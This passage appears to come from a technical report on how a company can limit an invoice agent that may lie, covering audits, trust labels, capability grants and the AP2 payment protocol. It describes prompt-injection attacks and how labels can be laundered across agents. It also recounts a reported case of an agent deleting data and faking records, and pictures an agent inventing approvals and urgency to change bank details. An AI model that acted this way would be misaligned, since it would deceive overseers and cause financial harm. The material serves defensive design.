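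Sampling is poor at finding a few false payments. Auditors looking for fraud use discovery sampling, which is designed to give a chosen chance of finding at least one rare item. In an example from *Statistical Sampling*, a guide by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), 5 of 500 items contain errors, and evaluators need to examine 225 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The caps make this weakness tolerable because five false payments would cost at most €2,500.

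The company's audit schedule also matters. If clerks do eight audits a week and finish them by Wednesday, an agent that can see this has two days without checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an opponent who counts inspections and breaks the rules freely once they run out. With one inspection available over five days and a penalty as large as the gain, the inspector should use it on the first day with a probability of one in six. If it remains unused, the probability rises each day and reaches certainty on the fifth. The company could more simply decide at random whether to audit each payment, independently and with no weekly quota, so that no one can predict the next audit from past ones.

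Audits of payments also can't reveal invoices the agent ignored. According to the PCAOB, an auditor looking for omissions in company accounts has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. The clerk should likewise draw some of the sample from the mailbox.

### Three classes of action

The company can now put every row of the register into one of three classes:

- **Act at once** if even a long run of false statements would do little harm before a record outside the agent's control exposed it.
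- **Act and audit** if each loss is small, caps limit the total, and checking every case would cost more than it saves.
- **Never act without confirmation** if a single false statement could cause an unacceptable loss, or if confirmation costs next to nothing.

The table adds the ninth row, about recalling a payment, and splits the delivery row at €500.

| Statement | Class | Reason or condition |
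|---|---|---|
| "Batch complete" | Act at once | The archive keeps every email, and the nightly count exposes missing invoices before morning |
| "Goods received: yes", under €500 | Act and audit | Asking every buyer costs more than honest errors do, and the caps limit lies |
| "Goods received: yes", €500 or more | Never without confirmation | The warehouse scan takes seconds |
| "This supplier has new bank details" | Never without confirmation | The clerk phones the number already on file |
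| "Delivery query resolved" | Never without confirmation | The next session looks up the delivery again |
| "Matches order and delivery", above €10,000 | Never without confirmation | The manager opens the order and the scans herself |
| "I need to edit supplier records" | Never without confirmation | The permission would let the agent get around other limits |
| "Accounts reconciled" | Never without confirmation | A program can compare the ledger with the bank statement |
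| "We have paid your invoice" | Never without confirmation | The notice waits until the bank shows the payment |
| "The bank can't recall this payment" | Never without confirmation | The clerk phones the bank in any case |

Most rows fall into the strictest class because good evidence is already available. The finance director doesn't need to estimate how often the agent lies about reconciliation, since a program can compare the two records every morning at almost no cost. Only the small payments need the audit calculation.

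The rule can be looser when the agent enters "goods received: no". The payment service can then hold the payment without checking the entry, because a false "no" usually causes only a late payment. The company should still count the holds, since suppliers could stop delivering if hundreds of payments were late.

### Small sums, split payments and unreliable undo

A cap on each payment doesn't stop many small losses from adding up. The IAEA distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which it takes that quantity in small amounts over time. *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening agents' tool calls, addresses both sudden and gradual losses by combining a hard gate with a running total of the loss from a sequence of actions. The payment service can likewise total its unconfirmed payments and require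 confirmation for all further payments once the total reaches a limit.

The agent can also split a large payment, so a €2,000 invoice might be entered as five instalments of €400, none of which needs confirmation. To prevent this, the service should apply the €500 limit to the total paid to each bank account over a month. The agent would then need 20 accounts to pay out €10,000 on false statements within the month. The account numbers have to come from supplier records that the agent can't edit, or it could get around the limit by inventing suppliers.

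Undoing an action is less dependable if it relies on the agent's report. Suppose the company lets the agent edit a purchasing file because the agent saves a copy first. "Backup saved" is another unconfirmed statement, and if it is false, the edit was never reversible. The scheme proposed by Waghmare and Sufi treats an edit as irreversible unless the system has confirmed the saved copy beforehand. The confirmation should come from the storage system, since the agent's own report can't confirm its backup.

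Someone also has to notice that an action needs to be undone. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the user in the Replit case said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data and had wrongly ruled out a rollback. Plausible fake records can delay recovery until it is no longer possible.

Even a genuine undo can cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which an agent edited a file, someone else edited it later, and the saved copy was then restored. Restoring it erased the other person's work every time. A more careful procedure merged the versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left the file unchanged when the edits overlapped. If the company restores Monday's purchasing file on Wednesday, it may lose the corrections a clerk made on Tuesday.

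### Fixed prohibitions or case-by-case decisions

Some people prefer a short list of actions that the agent's word can never trigger to a calculation for each case. One reason is that the inputs to the calculation may come from the agent. If it reports that a supplier will stop deliveries unless the company pays €3,000 today, waiting to verify the debt seems riskier, and the clerk may pay without verifying it because of a second statement that is also unconfirmed. If the list includes payments, the clerk has to verify the debt first, whatever the agent says about the deadline.

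Fixed rules also prevent good average results from excusing a serious failure. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard record of evidence that a financial agent stays within its limits, and they would withhold it from any agent that fails a critical safety test, however well it performs on average. Committing to rules in advance can also deter violations. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to a random schedule does better than one who doesn't, because the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. This deterrence depends on a penalty, so it may not work on an AI agent.

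The main objection is that prohibitions also interrupt legitimate work. Waghmare and Sufi applied a cautious approval policy to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the policy would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 tasks that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. People who get that many requests may start approving them without looking, which would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

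People also disagree about what belongs on the list. When one author reviewed the draft reversibility labels with AI help, his ratings matched 75 of the 148 and were stricter on 67. Regulators haven't settled the question for payments. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed a framework under which financial firms would assess an agent's actions before it takes them, but Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance. For some decisions about people, the law already forbids relying solely on a machine.

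The company can use the calculation to set the limits and still enforce them as fixed rules. Its staff choose the €500 cap, the daily limit and the audit rate in advance, using costs they have measured themselves. They review these settings when audits turn up false payments or the agent gets a new tool. Between reviews, the payment service applies the limits without exceptions. If the agent marks the €3,000 invoice as urgent, a clerk can check the delivery sooner, but the service still holds the payment until the result is in.

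## Tracking unverified information through the system

The payment service can hold an unconfirmed delivery statement only if it can tell that the statement came from the agent. This gets harder as data moves between systems. For example, the agent writes "goods received: yes", a nightly job copies the field into the stock planner's database, and a week later a reordering program reads it there as an ordinary company record. *Information-flow control* tracks where data came from by attaching a label to each piece. Programs pass the label on whenever they copy or combine the data, and the system checks it before any action that matters.

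### Labels and the check before an action

An *integrity label* records whether data came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. The symbol means that trusted data may flow into places meant for untrusted data, but not the other way round. Labels with such an order, and a rule for combining any two of them, form a *lattice*. The combining operation is the join, written ⊔:

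T ⊔ T = T  
T ⊔ U = U  
U ⊔ U = U

If a program computes y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

label(y) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

An output is only as trusted as its least trusted input. A stock count that adds up 49 warehouse scans and one of the agent's guesses is untrusted as a whole. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes more detailed labels that list everyone who might have written to the data. When data is combined, the new label is the union of the inputs' lists.

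Before a tool call with the arguments a₁ to aₙ, the system tests whether

label(decision) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = T

where label(decision) covers everything that went into the choice to make the call. Without that term, the check would miss the most common false statement in the invoice example. "Goods received: yes" is never an argument to the payment tool, which takes an amount and an account. It only determines whether the tool runs.

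*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents mathematically as programs, states that with correct labelling, changes to untrusted data "cannot influence any value that tests as trusted". For example, changing the agent's "yes" to "no" would leave every value labelled trusted the same. If this change made a payment labelled trusted disappear, the agent's answer must have influenced the payment by a route that the labels didn't cover.

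### Two older models of integrity

Kenneth Biba set out rules for integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), when most work on computer security was about keeping data secret. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data below its own integrity level or write data above it. A payment program could therefore never open a supplier's email, because the email would have a lower integrity level than the program.

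Biba's low-water-mark variant is more flexible. A program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read and stays there. An agent that opens a supplier's email can't issue payments for the rest of the session, even for invoices unrelated to the email.

Under these rules, data can only become less trusted, yet a business needs data from outside. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson start from bookkeeping and distinguish constrained data, whose validity the system protects, from unconstrained data, such as whatever a user types at a keyboard. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data. A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must, for every possible input, either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it. Whoever certifies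 a procedure may not run it. Clark and Wilson also want different people to handle the order, the arrival of the goods, the invoice and the payment for a purchase.

Researchers now use the term *endorsement* for a controlled step that raises data from untrusted to trusted after a check. The agent's reports are unconstrained data in Clark and Wilson's sense, since they could contain anything. A program that compares each report with the warehouse scan and accepts or rejects it could serve as the transformation procedure. The person who certifies the program has to consider every report the agent could write, including one with two order numbers in one field.

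### FIDES and CaMeL

Most agent designs that use these ideas aim to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions enter the context of the planner, the model that chooses each step. Both carry the label T.
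2. The planner calls a tool, for example to read three emails. The tool returns each field with its own label, and the email bodies carry U.
3. Showing those bodies to the planner would lower its context to U. FIDES stores them in variables instead and shows the planner only the variables' names.
4. The planner can pass a variable to another tool unread. It can also have a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, extract something from the text. The answer goes into a new variable that also carries U.
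5. If the planner needs to see what a variable contains, it can open it, but its context then becomes untrusted.
6. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against that tool's policy. A messaging tool might accept untrusted text but require a trusted recipient.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how a privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores it with tags called capabilities. The tags record where the value came from and who may receive it, and the interpreter checks them before each tool call.

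An email can't make a CaMeL agent forward the mailbox if the program contains no forwarding step. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted data can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program contains "if the goods arrived, pay", a false "yes" leads to the payment without changing the program. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses this by giving every step inside a branch the label of the condition that led there, so the payment is labelled as untrusted if the "yes" was.

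Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, now an old model, a plain agent carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding variables, and to none once it also enforced the policies. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, an advantage that a company lacks.

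### If the agent itself may lie

These systems treat outside data as untrusted but assume that the planning model can be trusted. Costa and colleagues list the language models among the trusted parts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and does not cover invented facts or misread tasks. Girrens and Wang exclude failures of the model's own alignment. Trusting the planner is reasonable for research on prompt injection, but it means that a false statement from the planner can carry the label T.

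Something similar happened in Costa and colleagues' tests. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were labeled T, but not the subject lines, which FIDES had hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject lines. The policy allowed this because the agent had read only trusted data, even though its conclusion was a guess.

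If the agent may lie, its own output has to start as untrusted, whatever it has read:

label(output) = label(inputs) ⊔ U = U

Nothing the agent says can then reach a protected action without endorsement.

The request to change a supplier's bank details shows the difference this makes. Suppose the clerk skips the phone call to the supplier whenever the system labels the request T, and a fraudster emails the company a new account number for a real supplier. Under both assumptions, the email and the number that the quarantined model extracts from it are labeled U, so the check stops the request.

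Suppose no email arrived. The agent has read only its instructions and the company's supplier records, all labelled T, and it asks to change an account number to one that it invented or copied with two digits swapped. In FIDES, whatever the planner writes gets the same label as the planner's context, so the new number is labelled T and the clerk enters it. If the company treats the agent as an untrusted source, the same request is labelled U and waits.

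| Source of the account number in the request | If the company trusts the planning model | If the agent may lie |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's email | U: the check stops it | U: the check stops it |
| The agent's invention or copying error | T: the clerk enters it | U: waits for endorsement |
| Another supplier's genuine account, from company records | T: the clerk enters it | The agent's choice carries U: waits for endorsement |
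| A real supplier's email about its new bank | U: the check stops it | U: waits for endorsement |

In the third row, the number is genuine but belongs to someone else, so the label has to cover the agent's decision to use it, not just the number.

The fourth row describes the company's normal business, which a system with no way to endorse data would always block. The clerk's usual phone call endorses the account number, as long as the clerk types in the number the supplier reads out. The new record then comes from the supplier, and the agent's request only prompted the call. The endorsement covers only the account number. If the request also said that the supplier wanted early payment, that part would still be labeled U.

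The same reasoning applies to evidence that the agent looks up. In FIDES, a tool's result takes on the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. If the agent's choices are labelled U, so is a delivery record it fetches from the warehouse's own database, because the agent could have chosen the wrong record, such as last month's. To get a result labelled T, the payment service has to do the lookup itself, with an order number from the purchasing system.

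When everything the agent writes is labelled U, the labels no longer distinguish its true statements from its false ones. They are still useful downstream, in the ledger and the stock planner's database, where someone needs to know which entries are supported only by the agent's statements.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this stricter assumption. It assumes that an attack, an invented fact or poor reasoning may lead the model to propose any tool call. In its system, the model can't forge an approval or alter a call after someone has approved it. But the trust label still depends on what the model has read, so if the model proposed a wrong payment after reading only trusted data, the payment would pass the label check. To stop it, the company would have to require a separate approval for payments.

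*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a way to block some false outputs. Agents act by writing programs in Haskell, a language whose types can restrict what a program does. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of the type "Trusted", which the agent can get only by fetching a DBLP record. The agent can sort and filter the records, but a program that tries to write an invented entry fails the type check and never runs. The agent could still choose the wrong paper. A company could likewise create a type for confirmed account numbers and let only the clerk's call-back form produce values of that type.

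### Memory, files and other agents

In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice from yesterday. If the agent's memory kept the number but lost the label marking it as unverified, the payment goes to the attacker even though no instruction looked suspicious.

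SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a short description. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description. It writes a complete plan, and a program checks all the labels in the plan before any tool runs. When the plan retrieves the stored account number, Monday's label comes back with it.

The planner writes the description of what a stored value means, and later planners read it as trusted information, so the description is a weak point if the agent may lie. An entry described as "delivery confirmed by warehouse" could contain the agent's own guess. The company should also label these descriptions U, along with the progress notes the agent writes for its next session.

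Files cause a similar problem, since a shell command can copy data from one file to another without the agent seeing it. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command shell that records which files and network addresses each command opens, combines their labels, and attaches the result to every file the command changes. The labels are stored in the file system, where they survive a restart and the agent's commands can't edit them. Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer until they pass the policy check. It checks network requests before sending them, because they can't be undone.

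Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first read job applications from a database, the second coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The coordinator handled the database text as untrusted, then pasted its summary into the instruction for the third agent. That agent treated its whole instruction as a trusted request and sent the data to both recipients.

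The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. To prevent it, they send instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data as part of its instructions. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels.

People can also make unverified data look trustworthy by re-entering it. If the clerk copies an account number from the agent's message into the supplier records, the system records the clerk as the number's source. The form should therefore include a field for where the number came from, and preferably import the number with its label.

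### What the checks cost

This protection leaves some tasks unfinished. Each row of the table compares a system with a less restricted version or alternative. The rows use different models and tasks, so they aren't comparable with one another.

| Source and test | Successful attacks with checks | Tasks completed without these checks | Tasks completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues: FIDES against a plain agent, banking tasks | 0 | 98.8% | 52.5% |
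| Girrens and Wang: SPA, single requests | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Girrens and Wang: SPA, linked requests | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: Flowsh against a permissive sandbox, office tasks, nobody to approve exceptions | 0 of 40 | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Kravchenko and colleagues: APPA, simulated business tasks | 0 of 600 | 90.0–92.5% | 88.0–90.0% |

SPA's 0.2% attack success rate includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though the system had rejected the plan.

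Most of the losses come from labels that spread until too much is marked untrusted. In the Flowsh trials without approvals, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but just 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to read a file and follow what it contains, which is also most of an invoice agent's work.

Labels spread this far partly because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced a particular sentence. Designers therefore give each output the join of all input labels, even if the model ignored most of the inputs. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method that identifies the influential messages and regenerates the answer from those alone, but they don't use it in FIDES. Flowsh is similarly cautious and treats any file that a command opens as read.

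APPA's loss is much smaller because it gives agents ways to recover after a check fails. An agent can start a temporary branch, read an untrusted page there, return a short answer in a fixed format and discard the rest, so the main context keeps its label. When the experimenters removed these branches with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% on business tasks they had written themselves. On an outside benchmark, APPA completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs across the business tasks and the outside benchmark.

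Kolluri and colleagues tell the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions the check would block. With o3-mini, an older model, their system Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action.

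That saves time, but it falls short of Clark and Wilson's standard because the user may endorse the email without checking anything. Endorsing a whole message is also riskier than endorsing one field. For example, a clerk who endorses a supplier's email so that the agent can process its ten invoices also endorses a new bank account listed in the footer.

Even careful tracking records only where data came from, not whether it is true. If a dock worker scans the wrong pallet, the mistaken record will carry T. In the Flowsh tests, data from software package repositories carried T by default, although a repository can host a malicious package. Conversely, even if 99.5% of the agent's delivery statements are true, all of them carry U until someone or something confirms them.

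### What the zeros are worth

Papers on several of these systems report no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but newer models resist many of its attacks without their protection. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all 105 attacks tested, even with policy enforcement switched off. Those attacks paired 21 tasks with 5 planted instructions, all from the benchmark's messaging suite, so the result doesn't cover the banking tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out, saying that leading models already resist its standard attacks.

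A score of zero on such a test no longer shows that the defence did anything. In the SPA experiments on single requests, turning on the label checks reduced successful attacks from 4 in 949 to none, while task completion fell by almost half. The benchmark is still useful for measuring this drop in task completion. FIDES's older result is better evidence of protection, because 152 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o without the defence.

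Zhou and colleagues therefore made the test harder by replacing a subagent's whole prompt with the attacker's text. Without policies, between 15.5% and 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attempts on each model succeeded. The policies also reduced the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.7 completed under attack, from 523 to 351. Kim and colleagues went further by letting a simulated attacker dictate everything the model produced after it read the planted text.

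These tests are more convincing because they don't depend on the model's good behaviour after the attack. But none of these experiments measures what happens when an agent lies strategically from the start, while its context still carries the label T. The simulated attacker takes over only when untrusted text arrives, and by then the context carries the label U.

### Narrow answers

A system can also restrict the form of an untrusted answer. FIDES orders data types by how much information they can carry:

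yes/no ⊑ item from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A planner can check whether an email contains a meeting request by having the quarantined model answer only yes or no. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because a single bit can't carry an attacker's instructions. APPA's fixed formats similarly allow yes/no values, bounded numbers and items from closed lists, but no free text. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that the model inside the branch "may still choose a false allowed value", and they let the company decide whether to treat the answer as trusted.

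Limiting the agent to a fixed list of answers reduces the damage a false statement can do, but how much depends on what each permitted answer triggers. If the invoice agent can write any account number into a payment, it can send money to an account that nobody at the company has heard of. If it has to pick from the 400 suppliers on file, the worst it can do is pay the wrong supplier, which is a real business that the company can phone to ask for its money back.

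A false "Goods received: yes" can cost the company €60,000 even though the answer can't be made any narrower. The protection therefore has to come from the warehouse scan that the payment service requires.

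## Permissions the agent cannot gain by asserting something

Limiting the agent to the 400 suppliers on file protects the company only if the agent can't add suppliers to the file. It doesn't have permission to add them, but it can request permission by stating who it acts for, what someone told it and why it needs access. If an administrator grants permission based on those statements, one false statement is enough to remove the limit. Permissions therefore have to come from a source the agent can't imitate, and the tools have to check that source instead of the agent's explanation.

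### Four principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, four of which apply directly to an agent's request for access.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission. The invoice agent, for example, needs to read purchase orders but not the payroll. The principle does not specify who decides what the job requires. If the agent decides, it can gain permission to edit supplier records just by writing that it needs to.

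Under *fail-safe defaults*, a program has no access unless a rule grants it. If the company instead lists what the agent may not do, it might forbid editing bank details but overlook a new tool for merging duplicate supplier records, which can replace one bank account with another. Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon reports, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access can go unnoticed for years.

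*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access. A payment service that checks the agent's permission in the morning and reuses the result all day will keep paying after the finance manager withdraws the permission at noon. The service also needs to reliably identify the source of each request, and it can't do that from a line in the agent's message such as "on behalf of the finance manager".

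*Separation of privilege* means that an action requires separate authorization from two people or programs, so that deceiving one of them is not enough. For example, the company could require both the manager's approval and the clerk's entry to change a supplier's account number. But if the clerk relies on the agent's word that the manager has approved, one false statement from the agent is enough to get the number changed.

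### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse a permission it holds legitimately, because it works for several people at once. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

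The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The compiler drew authority from both its own permission and the user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy considers having the compiler check file names but finds no good rule, because the directory held other sensitive files and a user might have a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

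The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a sales assistant who isn't allowed to make payments asks the agent to pay a friend's invoice for €400. The payment service has an *access control list*, which names everyone who may use it. The agent is on the list and the sales assistant isn't, but the service checks only the agent's login.

Hardy's solution is a *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Likewise, anyone who asks the invoice agent for a payment would have to supply a capability for that payment, and the sales assistant has none.

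This fully solves the problem for a program that is merely confused. An agent that lies could still use a capability from the manager to carry out the assistant's request, if it has both at once. The company can prevent this by running each person's tasks in a separate session with only that person's capabilities, and by making each capability valid for only one specific payment.

### A signed grant, step by step

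Capabilities began as objects that an operating system kept in its own memory. Between separate companies and services, a digital signature can do the same job. The signer computes it from a text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change to the text. A signed grant works like this:

1. A person with the authority to do so specifies which agent may use which tool, on what, up to what limit and until when. They sign the grant on a screen that the agent doesn't control.
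2. The agent attaches the grant to each call it makes to the tool.
3. Ordinary code in the tool checks the grant. No model takes part in this decision, and any reason the agent gives has no effect on it.
4. If the call falls outside the grant, the tool refuses it. The agent can ask for more, but the request goes to the person who issued the grant, and the old grant stays as it was.
5. That person issues a new grant or declines. If the agent hands part of its work to another agent, it can pass on the same permissions or fewer.

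For a payment, the check in the third step comes to

allowed = signature valid ∧ not expired ∧ not withdrawn ∧ payee in scope ∧ (spent + amount ≤ budget)

where ∧ means "and". The agent's explanation doesn't appear in the formula, so "urgent", "the manager agreed" and an empty message all produce the same result. The tool also has to keep the figure for "spent" itself, because an agent that reports its own spending can always report that there is money left.

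The formula protects the company only if the agent can't change its inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that determining whether someone can access a file also requires checking whether they can change the rule that controls access, and whether they can change who may change that rule. An agent that can't edit supplier records may still be able to reset the clerk's password or edit the settings file that lists whose signatures the payment service accepts.

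### What a merchant can verify

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this design to shopping. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible, so it requires designers to regard every model and agent as a potential attacker.

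The signed grants are called *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user will be away when the purchase happens, both begin as *open* mandates, which set conditions for a future purchase. In the documentation's example, the agent may buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9, from one named shop, for up to $200, within an hour.

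The agent drafts these conditions, and the user reads and signs them on a *trusted surface*, such as a wallet app. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, no language model may operate this surface. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's secret key. When the agent finds the sneakers for $199, the shop signs the cart. The agent then signs *closed* mandates for that cart and sends them with the open ones the user signed. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the payment mandate before it releases a payment token, and the shop checks the checkout mandate before it completes the sale.

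| What the agent claims | Who can check it | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|
| "My user allowed me to buy this from you" | The shop | The item, quantity and seller in the signed mandate |
| "This is the cart you offered" | The shop | A digital fingerprint of the cart the shop signed |
| "I am the agent that my user authorised" | The shop and the credential provider | A signature that matches the key in the mandate |
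| "My user agreed to pay this much" | The credential provider | The $200 limit in the mandate |
| "These are the shoes my user would like best" | Neither | Nothing in the mandate settles it |

If the shop's software doesn't recognise a type of condition in a mandate, AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires it to treat the condition as failed. The shop can then send the purchase back to the user for direct approval. This fail-safe default means an agent gains nothing by inventing a condition that nobody can evaluate.

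A strategic liar would instead exploit how mandates are drafted and reused. Because the agent drafts the mandate, it can propose gold sneakers to a user who asked for running shoes, and only the user can catch the substitution by reading the screen. The rule against using one mandate for several purchases is also weak. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, but it allows, and does not require, the credential provider and the payment processor to reject overlapping purchases. A company that expects its agent to lie should require both to reject such purchases.

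AP2 shows in detail how to authorise one kind of action, but official guidance on agents' permissions in general is at an earlier stage. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, consists mostly of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and whether its identity data should last only as long as a task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the centre plans a demonstration project. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

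Better identification would help a payment service tell the company's agent from an impostor, but the real agent would pass any identity check even when its request was false.

### The invoice agent asks for a new bank account

Here are the grants that the invoice agent could hold, using the limits from the earlier calculations.

| What the agent may do | Who signs the grant | What the tool enforces | Duration |
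|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, purchase orders and warehouse scans | IT administrator | No changes to any record | One month |
| Pay less than €500 | Finance manager | 40 payments a day, and €500 a month to each account on file | One week |
| Pay €500 to €10,000 | Finance manager | The payment service finds the matching scan | One week |
| Pay more than €10,000 | Finance manager, for each payment | The exact invoice, account and amount | One day |
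| Request a change of bank details | IT administrator | The request joins the clerk's queue and changes nothing | One month |

Suppose the agent reports that the finance manager has approved a new account for a supplier, and that the supplier will stop deliveries unless the change goes through by noon. The agent then calls the tool that edits supplier records. The tool rejects the call because it finds no grant, and it does not check whether the manager approved the change.

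The agent then puts the request in the clerk's queue and says again that the manager approved the change. The clerk's form has no field where the agent can enter an approval. If the manager had approved the change, the form would show her signature, which only her login can produce. The form has no signature, so the clerk treats the request as unapproved.

Even with a genuine signature, the clerk would still have to make the usual phone call, because the manager can approve a change to the record but doesn't know which account belongs to the supplier.

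As a last attempt, the agent asks the IT administrator for permission to edit supplier records, saying there is a backlog. The administrator doesn't need to check this if the company has a fixed rule that no person or agent that can make payments may also edit the accounts those payments go to. Even if the backlog is real, the administrator can refuse and give the clerk some help with it.

AP2 wouldn't provide all of this protection as it stands. Its payment mandates can limit the payees, the amount, the total budget and the dates, which suits the invoice agent. But they identify a payee by an ID, a name and a website, so the payee would still match if someone changed the supplier's account number. AP2 allows new kinds of condition, so the company could add one for the account number. Any bank whose software didn't support the new condition would have to reject the payment.

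### Tasks whose needs are unknown in advance

Invoices are repetitive, so the company can write the grants before the agent starts, but many other agents get a new task every few minutes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The narrowest workable policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. This policy could be written only after the user typed the request.

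A program or a second model can derive such a policy from the request. If the user next asks for a summary of issue 745, and that issue depends on another one, the agent has a good reason to read more. However, it learned that reason from a web page that an attacker may have edited. Clearing the agent's context and deriving a new policy is safe but discards useful work. If a model instead derives the wider policy from everything in the agent's context, an attacker's text or the agent's own claims can influence what the agent is permitted to do.

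Even a good policy needs a place where a program can enforce it. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule that allows a click at some point on the screen doesn't specify what the click will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. In these messages, posting a comment looks different from deleting a project. Website developers supply information about what the messages mean. Predicting the right policy for these messages from a user's request remains an open problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that enforcing a policy perfectly doesn't show that the policy matches what the user wanted.

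The person who issues a grant can set conditions in advance for widening it, but only for needs they foresee. Suppose an invoice refers to a contract that the agent can't open. The grant could allow access to any contract whose number appears on the purchase order, and the document store could look up that number in the purchasing system. The agent would then get access when it needs it, based on a record it can't edit.

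### Broad grants and false arguments

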